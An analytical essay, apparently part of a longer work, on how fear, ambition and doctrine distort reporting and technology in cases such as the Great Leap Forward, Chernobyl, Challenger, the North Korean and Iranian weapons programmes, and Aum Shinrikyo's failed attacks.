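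False reports can add up to a large error even if no official exaggerates by much. If a village grows 100 tonnes of grain and its report passes through five levels of officials who each add 10 per cent, the central government receives a report of 161 tonnes. If it then takes 30 per cent of the reported harvest, or 48 tonnes, planners will think the villagers have 113 tonnes left, when they actually have 52.

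Some officials exaggerate their figures more than others, so a government can't correct the reports by taking the same percentage off each one. An honest official also looks incompetent beside neighbours who inflate theirs.

### The Great Leap Forward

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to outproduce Britain. He also wanted to achieve communism before the Soviet Union did, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. The state merged farms into huge communes, where villagers ate in communal kitchens and could not legally store their own grain.

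Chinese officials competed to report record yields, which newspapers called "satellites" after Sputnik. Some moved ripe rice from several fields into one for visitors to admire. An article under the name of Qian Xuesen, the missile scientist, calculated from the energy in sunlight that yields could in principle be about twenty times as high as good yields at the time. The government first announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958. It cut the figure to 250 million the next summer, and later official statistics give 200 million, which makes the original claim nearly 90 per cent too high.

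Mao also wanted to double steel production in a year. Tens of millions of people built small furnaces and melted down scrap, including cooking pots and tools. Much of the metal was useless, and crops rotted because the people who should have harvested them were working at the furnaces.

Close planting came from Lysenko, who claimed that plants of the same species do not compete with one another. Officials ordered farmers to sow seed at several times the usual density, and many seedlings choked. Farmers knew this would happen, but few could safely refuse.

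In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai wrote Mao a private letter criticising the exaggeration and waste of the Great Leap Forward. Mao had the letter circulated, denounced Peng and replaced him. The party then punished some three million members and officials in a campaign against "right opportunists". Mao had been moderating some of the Leap's policies before the meeting, but afterwards, with the state about to collect grain from the autumn harvest, officials had strong reason to keep reporting success. Most of the famine deaths came in the next year, and the death rate peaked in the spring of 1960.

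### Quotas and ambition

False reports may have caused fewer of the deaths than this account suggests. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) studies 19 provinces that accounted for about 87 per cent of the famine deaths. It estimates that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside had about 2,300 calories per person per day, almost three times what people needed to stay alive. People starved because the food was so unevenly distributed. During the famine, unlike in the other years studied, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more food per head.

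They attribute this to how the state set its quotas. It fixed each region's quota in advance from past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose a rich region normally grows 400 kilograms per person and a poor one 300, and the state leaves each with 250. The quotas are 150 and 50 kilograms per person. If both harvests then fall by a fifth and the quotas stay the same, the rich region keeps 170 kilograms per person and the poor one 190.

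Meng and colleagues roughly estimate that this mechanism explains 32–43 per cent of the famine deaths. Because the official harvest figures might be false, they also estimated harvests from weather and soil. For counties, they used the 1990 census to see how many people born around the famine had survived. The results were similar.

The same rigid quotas could have starved the best farming regions under a government with no ideology, even if no one had lied. But the quotas were rigid partly because political tension made it hard to report a bad harvest, so the estimate does not fully separate the effects of planning from those of fear. It also leaves more than half of the deaths to be explained by other causes.

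Ambition may have been one of those causes. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had the most to gain from promotion. They reported that alternates' provinces handed over about 3 per cent more excess grain and had about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. They also reported that rank explained nearly 17 per cent of the excess death rate, and concluded that careers mattered more than ideology.

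Those figures are no longer safe to rely on. In an *Expression of Concern* (2023), the editors of the American Political Science Review, which published the article, warned that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) had revisited the question by comparing leaders just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, who should otherwise have been similar. He found a gap in grain collection three times as large as the average one. But China had only about two dozen provinces, so few leaders can have been near the line. Ambitious officials plausibly took too much grain, but nobody has reliably measured how many deaths this caused.

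### Whether Mao's government knew

Afterwards the central government blamed local officials for deceiving it about the harvest. The charge was partly true but also a convenient excuse. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou, 2016) presents documents from Chinese state archives which indicate that the Leap's failure was soon evident and that officials purposely ignored it.

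Leaders who believed the inflated figures could also explain away evidence that the figures were wrong. When communes failed to deliver their quotas, officials treated the shortage as proof of disloyalty rather than of a poor harvest. They accused peasants of hiding grain and searched for it, sometimes violently.

The government began to respond systematically in the summer of 1960. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and became a net importer. In 1962 Mao's deputy Liu Shaoqi attributed the disaster 70 per cent to human factors and 30 per cent to natural ones, according to Asia for Educators' *The Great Leap Forward and Its Failure* (2024). Mao's Red Guards later persecuted Liu, who died in custody in 1969.

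### Reported growth and night-time lights

Autocracies still exaggerate, though usually much less than China did in 1958. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official growth figures for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with the countries' brightness at night, which satellites record and governments cannot easily fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies did, even after Martinez allowed for many other differences between the countries.

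He estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, so they report a true rate of 2 per cent as 2.7 per cent. After twenty years, the reported economy would be about 15 per cent larger than the real one. The gap is wider where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face fewer checks.

The study measures autocracy without separating dogmatic governments from others. It also measures what governments report publicly, and a dictator may publish a false figure while keeping an accurate one for himself. Sometimes he destroys the accurate one too. The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked their results, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*

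### The flaw in the Chernobyl reactor

The reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were RBMKs, which used graphite to slow neutrons and ordinary water for cooling. The water also absorbed neutrons, so when more of it turned to steam, the chain reaction could speed up. Operators slowed the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing control rods.

Most of these rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath them. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay below its graphite. Lowering the rod first pushed out this water, which briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. If operators had raised nearly all the rods, an emergency shutdown could therefore make the power surge. Later calculations showed that with very few rods effectively in the core, the shutdown system would have accelerated the reaction during its first eight seconds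 of operation.

Engineers had observed this effect in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and also at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. An accident in Leningrad in 1975 had already revealed related weaknesses. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group of nuclear experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that the chief designer told the other plants about the rods and promised changes that he never made. Chernobyl's operators did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

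The designers seem to have told the plant about the flaw, but without making its danger clear. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has published a translation of a letter they sent in February 1984, though nobody seems to have verified the translation independently. Chernobyl's director is on the mailing list. The letter describes the effect and proposes several remedies, but calls it "a known phenomenon" and says it had never occurred when all the rods dropped together. A director who read this would have had little reason to think that his shutdown button might destroy the reactor. The letter also proposed a limit on fully raised rods, but nobody added it to the operating instructions.

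Weak computing also contributed. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA printed in its 1992 report, said that designers had lacked adequate three-dimensional models of the reactor until shortly before the accident, partly because Soviet computers were outdated. The designers therefore failed to understand some of the danger, rather than concealing it.

### Two accounts of the accident

On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They ran the reactor at 200 megawatts, far below the planned 700, and had raised almost all the control rods. Soon after they began an emergency shutdown, the reactor exploded.

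Soviet scientists presented their explanation to foreign experts in Vienna that August. They blamed an unlikely combination of violations by the operators and did not mention the flaw in the rods. The advisory group found this plausible and largely adopted it in its first report, which the director general circulated with the IAEA document *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986). Analysts abroad then had trouble reproducing the power surge in computer simulations. Some suggested that the rods had contributed, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

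The 1992 report moved much of the blame to the reactor's design and the Soviet regulatory system. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, there was no prohibition on running below 700 megawatts; the experts had relied on what Soviet colleagues told them. The group still thought the operators had acted very unwisely, particularly in changing the test on the spot, and it was not certain what had started the surge. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for his role, rejected even this version. He argued in Nuclear Engineering International that if a reactor can explode under conditions its operators cannot avoid, the only answer is to prohibit its use.

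Marxist doctrine did not cover control rods, but the designers wanted to protect their reputations, ministries wanted electricity, and the state treated nuclear accidents as secrets. The 1992 report adds that no regulator was strong enough to resist the pressure for production.

### The rocket explosion of 1960

False reporting mattered less in the explosion that killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, on 24 October 1960. His crews were hurrying to launch a new missile, the R-16, before the anniversary of the revolution. They found leaks and electrical faults, but Nedelin had them repair the rocket without draining its fuel, and sat a short distance away to watch. The second-stage engine fired on the launch pad and caused the explosion. Estimates of the death toll range from about 75 to more than 120.

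Nedelin knew about the faults, so a more honest report would not have saved him. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash, but it investigated privately, and the missile flew successfully the following February. A secretive regime can correct a mistake quickly when its leaders want the product, although other engineers lose the chance to learn from the mistake.

### Challenger

Officials and managers in open societies ignore engineers' warnings too. On 28 January 1986, three months before Chernobyl exploded, the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather.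 NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

NASA managers also overstated the shuttle's safety, much as Chinese officials had inflated harvests, though the pressure on them came from a launch schedule and not a dictatorship. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100.

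The difference was greater after the Challenger accident. Within two weeks, Feynman dipped a piece of the seal in iced water at a televised hearing and showed that it lost its springiness. The Thiokol engineers testified that month. Some colleagues shunned them afterwards, but nobody arrested them.

| Failure | Earlier warning | Who exposed the cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | Peng's letter, July 1959 | Liu, to party officials, in 1962; foreign demographers estimated the deaths in the 1980s | Relief from summer 1960 |
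| R-16 missile | Leaks and electrical faults before launch | A secret commission in 1960; the Soviet press in 1989 | Successful flight in February 1961 |
| Chernobyl | Leningrad, 1975; Ignalina, 1983 | Foreign analysts after August 1986; Soviet experts in 1987 | Changes to rods and fuel after the accident |
| Challenger | Damaged seals on earlier flights | A presidential commission, February to June 1986 | Flights resumed in September 1988 with new joints |

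The comparison favours the United States partly because millions of people had seen Challenger break up on television. Democracies also hide information about military programmes. When a British reactor caught fire at Windscale in 1957, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the full report, and the public did not see it for thirty years. NASA also did not fully correct its mistakes after Challenger. In 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, after again getting used to damage that had not yet caused a disaster.

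Still, American institutions outside NASA could force it to answer questions. The IAEA's 1992 report draws a similar contrast between the two countries' nuclear industries. The United States made far-reaching changes after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Soviet officials could have read about that accident, but they did not act on its lessons.

### Fear of superiors and belief in doctrine

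Challenger and Chernobyl suggest that managers can ignore dangerous faults even when they have no doctrine to defend. Fear of the police makes the problem worse, but any organisation that rewards good news will have some of it. Most information distortion therefore comes from hierarchy and autocracy, and blaming all of it on dogma would greatly exaggerate the harm dogma does.

Close planting is the clearest case of harm caused by belief in China. Chinese leaders accepted a false theory of how plants grow and imposed it on farmers who knew better, rather than being misled by local officials' false harvest reports. Officials inflated yields more out of fear and ambition than belief, though belief in the Leap made the figures easier to accept.

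At Lushan, Mao seems to have punished Peng, his defence minister, mainly because he saw Peng's letter as a challenge to his authority. The letter had warned him accurately, so ignorance cannot explain the punishment. Mao was also not simply blinded by doctrine, since in April 1959 he had himself told local officials to report honestly and not to plant too densely. After Peng's punishment, doctrine spread the damage, because the party turned criticism of the Leap into the political crime of "right opportunism", and officials who had never met Peng could be guilty of it.

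A dictator can reduce fear without giving up power. Even Beria apparently tolerated delays that his bomb designers could explain. Leaders who want honest reports about a reactor, or about the safety of an AI system, could stop punishing people who bring bad news. That would not help if the news contradicted a doctrine that the leaders were unwilling to question.

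## The nuclear and missile programmes of North Korea and Iran

The Soviet Union and China could choose their bomb designers from hundreds of millions of people. North Korea has only about 26 million, most of them poor, yet it has tested six nuclear devices and flown missiles with enough range to reach the United States. Iran has about 90 million people and has enriched uranium most of the way to bomb grade. Both countries made this progress while richer governments tried to stop them.

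Both governments are dogmatic, but neither has banned much science. North Korea's official doctrine, Juche, demands national self-reliance and loyalty to the ruling Kim family, and the police can send critics and their relatives to prison camps. In Iran a senior cleric has final authority over the state, and courts have sentenced people to death for insulting Islam. Yet Iranian schools teach evolution, and in 2002 Ali Khamenei, then the supreme leader, approved research on embryonic stem cells. If doctrine has slowed either country's weapons engineers, it has probably been by limiting who may study, driving graduates abroad and cutting the country off from trade.

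### North Korea's foreign teachers

In 1956 North Korea helped found the Soviet bloc's nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, and North Korean scientists trained there for decades. The Soviet Union also supplied a small research reactor, which was running at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, by the mid-1960s. In the 1980s North Korea itself built the reactor that made the plutonium for its first bombs, following a published British design from the 1950s. The design suited an isolated country because it needed neither enriched uranium nor heavy water.

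North Korea's missile programme started with Soviet Scuds, which Egypt supplied around 1980. North Korean engineers took them apart, flew a copy in 1984, and later sold a larger version to Pakistan and Iran. Analysts disagree about how much help came from Soviet engineers who lost their incomes when the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 Russian officials stopped dozens of missile specialists and their relatives at a Moscow airport leaving for Pyongyang, and nobody knows how many others got through. Such people would have brought tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to write down and that engineers learn by working with people who have it.

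Some newer missiles also resemble foreign designs. Son (2025), in *North Korea fires missile after U.S. tightens sanctions*, reports that North Korea tested an upgraded short-range missile that analysts call the "North Korean Iskander", after a Russian missile.

### The Khan network

North Korea and Iran both got enrichment technology from Pakistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a firm that served Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He went home in 1975 with designs for Urenco's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate the two kinds of uranium. Pakistan bought parts to build them through a network of suppliers in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Khan then used the network to sell the technology to Iran from 1987, and later to North Korea and Libya. He confessed on television in 2004.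 Pakistan's government says he acted alone, but many outsiders doubt this.

The Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan supplied centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, with very different results. Libya bought the most complete package, including a bomb design, but had assembled almost nothing when it gave up its programme in 2003. Iran announced in 2006, nineteen years after its first purchase, that it had enriched uranium for reactor fuel for the first time. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall that its engineers said held 2,000. Libya probably fell behind the other two because it had too few people who could make thousands of centrifuges work.

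### Sixty years behind

| Achievement | First country | North Korea | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test | United States, 1945 | 2006 | 61 |
| Intercontinental missile flight | Soviet Union, 1957 | 2017 | 60 |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, 1957 | 2012 | 55 |
| Solid-fuel intercontinental missile flight | United States, 1961 | 2023 | 62 |

The gaps are similar, so North Korea neither closed the distance nor fell much further behind. They partly reflect how late it started. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), dates its weapons project from 1980 and treats the 2006 test as a failure and the 2009 test as the first success. By his dating, the project took 29 years, compared with four for Stalin's.

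Progress was faster after 2009. The 2006 explosion released less energy than a thousand tonnes of TNT, while most estimates for the sixth test, in September 2017, exceed 100,000 tonnes. North Korea called that device a hydrogen bomb, which outsiders can neither confirm nor rule out. A solid-fuel intercontinental missile followed in 2023, which crews can launch faster because they don't have to fuel it first.

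A country sixty years behind the frontier in nuclear weapons can still be dangerous, because a nuclear missile from the 1960s could destroy a modern city. The same lag would matter more in aircraft or submarines, which have to survive against the other side's latest equipment.

North Korea has kept expanding its arsenal. In April 2026 IAEA head Rafael Grossi put it at a few dozen warheads, according to Newsmax's *UN Watchdog* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026) records that President Trump gave the number as 57 in August, but such precision is hard to credit when the IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009. The agency relies mainly on satellite images and state media photographs. The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* describes how it used these to identify a second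 enrichment plant at Yongbyon and a newly operating annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang. On 18 November Grossi told the agency's board that North Korea had also extended the original Yongbyon plant, according to Arab News' *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

North Korea also carried out four weapons tests in a week in late October and early November, including tests of a new air-defence missile and a long-range cruise missile (The Korea Times, *N. Korea says test-fired new air defense missile system, long-range cruise missile*, 2026). Lee Choon-geun, a South Korean missile expert, told Reuters that testing so often may mean North Korea is preparing for mass production, possibly for export to Russia (*North Korea fires unidentified projectile towards sea off its east coast*, 2026).

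North Korea has sent Russia troops and ammunition for its war in Ukraine, and Ajker Patrika, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reports that North Korea received cash and technical knowledge in return. Grossi said in April that the IAEA had seen no evidence of Russian technology in the nuclear weapons programme. This is some evidence against such help, but satellites detect new buildings much more easily than advice from visiting engineers. Russia has openly helped North Korea at the UN, where in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea.

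### Rewards and punishments for engineers

In April 2012 North Korean state television admitted that a rocket meant to celebrate the hundredth birthday of the state's founder had failed to put its satellite into orbit. The engineers tried again in December and succeeded. In 2016 a medium-range missile failed in most of its eight tests, and the engineers switched to a different engine. Outsiders know of no purge of missile engineers after these failures. Kim Jong Un, who came to power at the end of 2011, has built districts of flats for scientists in Pyongyang. After an engine test in 2017, state media showed him carrying one of the people involved on his back.

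This treatment resembles Beria's apparent patience with his bomb designers, but not everyone receives it. When a new destroyer tipped over at its launch in May 2025, Kim called the accident a criminal act and the police detained the shipyard's chief engineer. Much about the missile engineers' lives is also secret, so they may seem safe partly because foreigners can see so little.

North Korea classifies families by what their ancestors did before and during the Korean War, and a bad classification can keep a gifted child out of the good universities where its weapons programmes recruit. Nobody can say how much talent this wastes, or how often the authorities make exceptions for mathematicians they need.

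### Stolen money

Sanctions make it hard for North Korea to earn foreign currency, so it steals some. A UN panel investigated 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, which TRT Global says brought in about 3 billion dollars for weapons. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, put the thefts at 660 million dollars for 2023 and 1.3 billion for 2024, according to Ajker Patrika. In February 2025 the exchange Bybit lost 1.5 billion in a single attack.

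Around 29 October 2026, thieves took more than 6 billion dollars from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames the North Korean group it also blames for the Bybit theft, according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026). North Korea denies it, and Trump has said that nobody yet knows. If the FBI is right, this one theft was worth twice as much as all those the UN panel investigated over seven years, and about a fifth of North Korea's annual output, as estimated by South Korea's central bank. The thieves will probably keep less than they took, because exchanges are trying to block the stolen coins.

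North Korea comes closest to the technological frontier in hacking. The country keeps almost all its citizens off the internet, but it picks out children who are good at mathematics and trains some of them to attack foreign networks. Deschide.md's *FBI acuză oficial Coreea de Nord de furtul criptomonedelor de la Binance* (2026) cites a 2020 American army report that put the main hacking unit at 6,000 people, some of them working from countries such as China, Russia and Malaysia. This is an extreme form of compartmentalisation, because the state has to expose some of its most talented young people to the outside world while shielding everyone else from it. Hacking also needs little equipment, so sanctions on machinery hardly affect it.

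North Korea can use the money from its large cryptocurrency thefts to buy foreign parts, fuel and food. By the time of those thefts, it had already gained experience, which money can't buy, from more than thirty years of building reactors and missiles.

### Iran's programme

Iran's nuclear programme is older than its Islamic government. The United States supplied a research reactor in 1967, and in the 1970s the Shah sent students to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to become nuclear engineers. Many specialists left after the 1979 revolution. The new government then closed the universities for about three years to purge them of opponents and un-Islamic teaching, in what it called the Cultural Revolution. It revived the nuclear programme in the mid-1980s, during the war with Iraq.

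The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme, which it stopped in 2003. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. Under a 2015 agreement, it limited uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 per cent. A bomb usually needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and most of the work needed to reach that level is done by 60. By 2021 Iran's engineers had also developed more efficient centrifuges than the ones Khan sold them.

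The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. Grossi has said that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to make them, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran may therefore have chosen to stay just short of a bomb rather than failed to build one. If so, a list showing the years since its programme began would make that restraint look like incompetence.

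Iran has done better in cheap weapons than in advanced ones. Its early ballistic missiles came from Libya and North Korea, and it later developed its own. The Shahed, a slow drone that flies into its target and explodes, uses many ordinary commercial parts, and investigators in Ukraine found mostly Western electronics inside those Russia had fired. Other countries had built exploding drones decades earlier, but Iran made them cheap enough to launch in swarms. In 2025 the American armed forces deployed a drone modelled on the Shahed. This is a rare case of the leading military power following a dogmatic state's example, though Iran's achievement was low cost and involved little new science.

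### Scientists killed and scientists who left

Assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and in 2020 a fifth, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons programme. Israel, which Iran blamed for these killings, said it killed more than a dozen others in June 2025. Fabian Waldinger found that German university departments recovered faster from bombing than from the loss of scientists, which suggests that the killings could do lasting harm. The harm may be smaller in Iran, however, because its engineers were using established methods and had many trained colleagues, while the German departments lost some of the people who were inventing modern physics.

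Iran loses far more skilled people to emigration than to assassination. Maryam Mirzakhani, the first woman to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, studied in Tehran and made her career in the United States. American surveys have found that around nine in ten Iranians who take doctorates in the United States intend to stay. Graduates leave because of inflation, sanctions and low pay as well as censorship, compulsory veiling and political arrests, and nobody has convincingly shown how much each matters. Popular figures for the total cost of this "brain drain" are mostly guesses. Emigration probably hurts universities and software companies more than the weapons programmes, which can offer security and prestige to those who stay.

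### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Both countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war whose heaviest fighting died down in April. Inspectors have since been able to visit the Bushehr power station but none of the enrichment plants. The IAEA still could not say where Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent was in its report of 13 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi said in June that it was widely thought to remain near an enrichment plant at Isfahan. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency does not know that plant's exact location.

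Estimates of the damage to Iran's arms industry conflict. In May 2026 the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the war had destroyed 90 per cent of Iran's defence industry and that Iran could not rebuild it for years, according to Business Standard's *Iran rebuilding drone, missile facilities faster than expected*. That same week Cohen and Bertrand (2026), in *Iran rebuilding military industrial base faster than expected, already producing drones*, reported that, according to American intelligence, Iran was already making drones again and recovering faster than all forecasts. Their sources attributed this to Russian and Chinese support and to the attacks doing less damage than the attackers had hoped. China denies supplying missile parts.

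By November Iran could make about 50 ballistic missiles a month and had at least 1,700 left, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes*. *Поне 1700 ракети* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Iran made missiles about twice as fast before the war. It also gives an Israeli estimate that Iran had 2,500 missiles before the war, and says Iran has fired at least 2,200 since. These figures are inconsistent, because even if Iran had kept building missiles at the pre-war rate of about 100 a month, it would have fewer than 1,200 left. The pre-war estimate was probably too low.

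Drones are the easiest weapons to replace because small workshops in many places can assemble them from commercial parts (Hilotin, 2026, *Iran rebuilds drone production 'faster than expected'*). Missiles need more specialised supplies, and *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026) gives a less favourable assessment of the recovery. Admiral Cooper's claim looks much too strong, but losing half the pre-war output is still serious.

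### Whether politicised management slows the bomb

Hymans found that nuclear weapons projects had become slower, even though catching up is easier than leading and should get easier still with time. Later designers can read much of the physics in textbooks and buy computers and machine tools that the first ones lacked. All seven projects that governments launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since, only three had succeeded when he wrote, after about 17 years on average.

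Hymans blames poor management for slowing the later projects. He argues that engineers work well when they have ample resources, control over their own work and some pride in the project. Rulers whose officials depend on personal favour tend to interfere, make threats and promote people who are loyal but incompetent, and most of the later projects were run under such rulers. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) mentions the Yugoslav leader Tito, who ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's test in 1974 and never got one. In The Diplomat (2012), Hymans accepts that export controls have also slowed projects in recent years, but considers them less important than management.

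The averages rest on very few cases. Of the three later successes, South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29, so without North Korea the average falls to under 12. Reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) also questioned Hymans's theory. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China were the kind of states that Hymans expects to fail, yet both built a bomb quickly. Gaurav Kampani added that Saddam Hussein mostly left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and they still made little progress, partly because their own chief was authoritarian. Iraq was also short of trained people and industry. It succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons under the same dictator.

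Hymans replied that weak institutions create a tendency that a skilled manager can overcome, as Marshal Nie Rongzhen did in China. That is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to disprove, much as compartmentalisation does for the theory that dogma holds back technology. He also welcomed Michael Chase's view that there was reason to doubt whether Pakistan and North Korea could soon enlarge or improve their arsenals. Within four years North Korea had tested a far more powerful bomb and an intercontinental missile. Hymans's theory could still hold if Kim Jong Un interferes less than his father did. The treatment of failed launches suggests this but does not establish it.

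Hymans's variable is also different from dogma, since a doctrinaire ruler can leave his engineers alone. Pakistan and South Africa are imperfect examples of less fanatical states to compare with. South Africa excluded most of its population from scientific careers because of race, yet with a well-organised state and a well-trained white minority it finished its bomb in five years. Pakistan's best physicist, Abdus Salam, left in 1974 after parliament declared his religious community non-Muslim. A state can evidently exclude many people and still succeed if it is only copying a known weapon and has enough competent people left.

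### Sanctions and poverty

UN sanctions cannot explain why North Korea's first nuclear test came so late, because the UN first imposed them in October 2006, after that test. American export controls are older and may explain some of the delay. Poverty may also explain some of it, especially after Soviet aid ended around 1990 and a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people. But Pakistan was poor too, and by Hymans's count it still finished faster, with help from China and designs that Khan had stolen.

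The UN greatly tightened its sanctions in 2016 and 2017, banning most of North Korea's exports, while the missile programme was making its fastest progress. The sanctions seem to have done more to impoverish the country than to stop its engineers, because the government funded weapons first. They probably did much more harm to civilian industry, where nobody would pay whatever it took to smuggle in parts.

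Sanctions result partly from doctrine, since both governments treat hostility to the United States as a principle. But democratic India also faced restrictions on nuclear trade after its 1974 test, so a state can bring sanctions on itself just by building a bomb. Juche also holds North Korea back by treating isolation as a virtue. For decades North Korea promoted vinalon, a stiff synthetic fibre made from local coal and limestone, while other countries moved on to cheaper and more comfortable materials.

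### AI and access to chips

Neither country is known to have trained an AI model near the frontier. North Korea has had a state institute for AI research since about 2013, and in March 2025 Kim Jong Un watched tests of attack drones that state media said used AI. Iran presented a prototype of a national AI platform the same year. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers linked to each government had used chatbots for tasks such as research and writing deceptive emails. These are modest uses of other people's technology, though secret work could be more advanced.

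The United States forbids the sale of advanced AI chips to either country. Smugglers probably bring some in, but outsiders do not know how many. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips in one place with a reliable power supply. That many chips would be hard to smuggle or hide, and North Korea is chronically short of electricity. South Korean firms, by contrast, make much of the memory used in the world's AI chips.

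Running an AI model takes far fewer chips than training one, and both countries can download open-weight models. North Korea's hackers, who have robbed cryptocurrency exchanges, might also try to steal the weights of a better model. North Korea would then not have to train the model itself, but it would still lack the chips to run many copies.

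## The weapons programmes of Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State

North Korea built its weapons with a whole country's schools and half a century of engineering behind it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, and the Islamic State, the jihadist group that ruled parts of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, had only a few years and far fewer specialists. Both wanted weapons of mass destruction but had more success with simpler weapons. Aum killed about 20 people with nerve gas and apparently nobody with germs or toxins. The Islamic State made crude chemical weapons, but it also made tens of thousands of mortar bombs and rockets.

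### Aum's money, members and legal protection

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded Aum as a yoga school in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. Most experts interviewed for the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) thought it had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, most of them in Russia. Janja Lalich, a sociologist who studies cults, repeats a claim that Aum was worth over a billion dollars. The origin of that figure is unclear, but Aum certainly had millions to spend on weapons.

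Asahara first taught that his followers could prevent the apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have come after February 1990, when Aum spent heavily on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. By then its members had murdered a lawyer who represented their families, along with his wife and baby son. About a dozen leaders carried out most of Aum's crimes themselves, which made it hard for any of them to leave.

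The Tokyo government had recognised Aum as a religious corporation in 1989. This gave it tax privileges and made the police reluctant to investigate. They did not solve the lawyer's murder until 1995, and CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes a study that calls their pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax". Aum therefore had about five years to experiment in a rich country with well-stocked suppliers, which is unusual for a terrorist group.

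### The failure of the biological weapons

Aum's leaders mixed science with science fiction. They were fascinated by guns that would atomise people and by mirrors several miles wide that would reflect sunlight from space. Some went to Serbia to search the papers of the inventor Nikola Tesla for an earthquake machine, and the sect bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium for a nuclear bomb. Bleek describes the leaders as having short attention spans and little interest in technical difficulties.

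The biological programme was more serious, but it failed completely. In 1990 members drove trucks past two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, spraying a liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin, a powerful bacterial poison. Nobody fell ill or even noticed. In 1993 they sprayed what they hoped was anthrax from the roof of a building in a residential district. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack two years later. Bleek thinks Aum probably never had a dangerous strain of either organism, and would have failed at several later stages even if it had.

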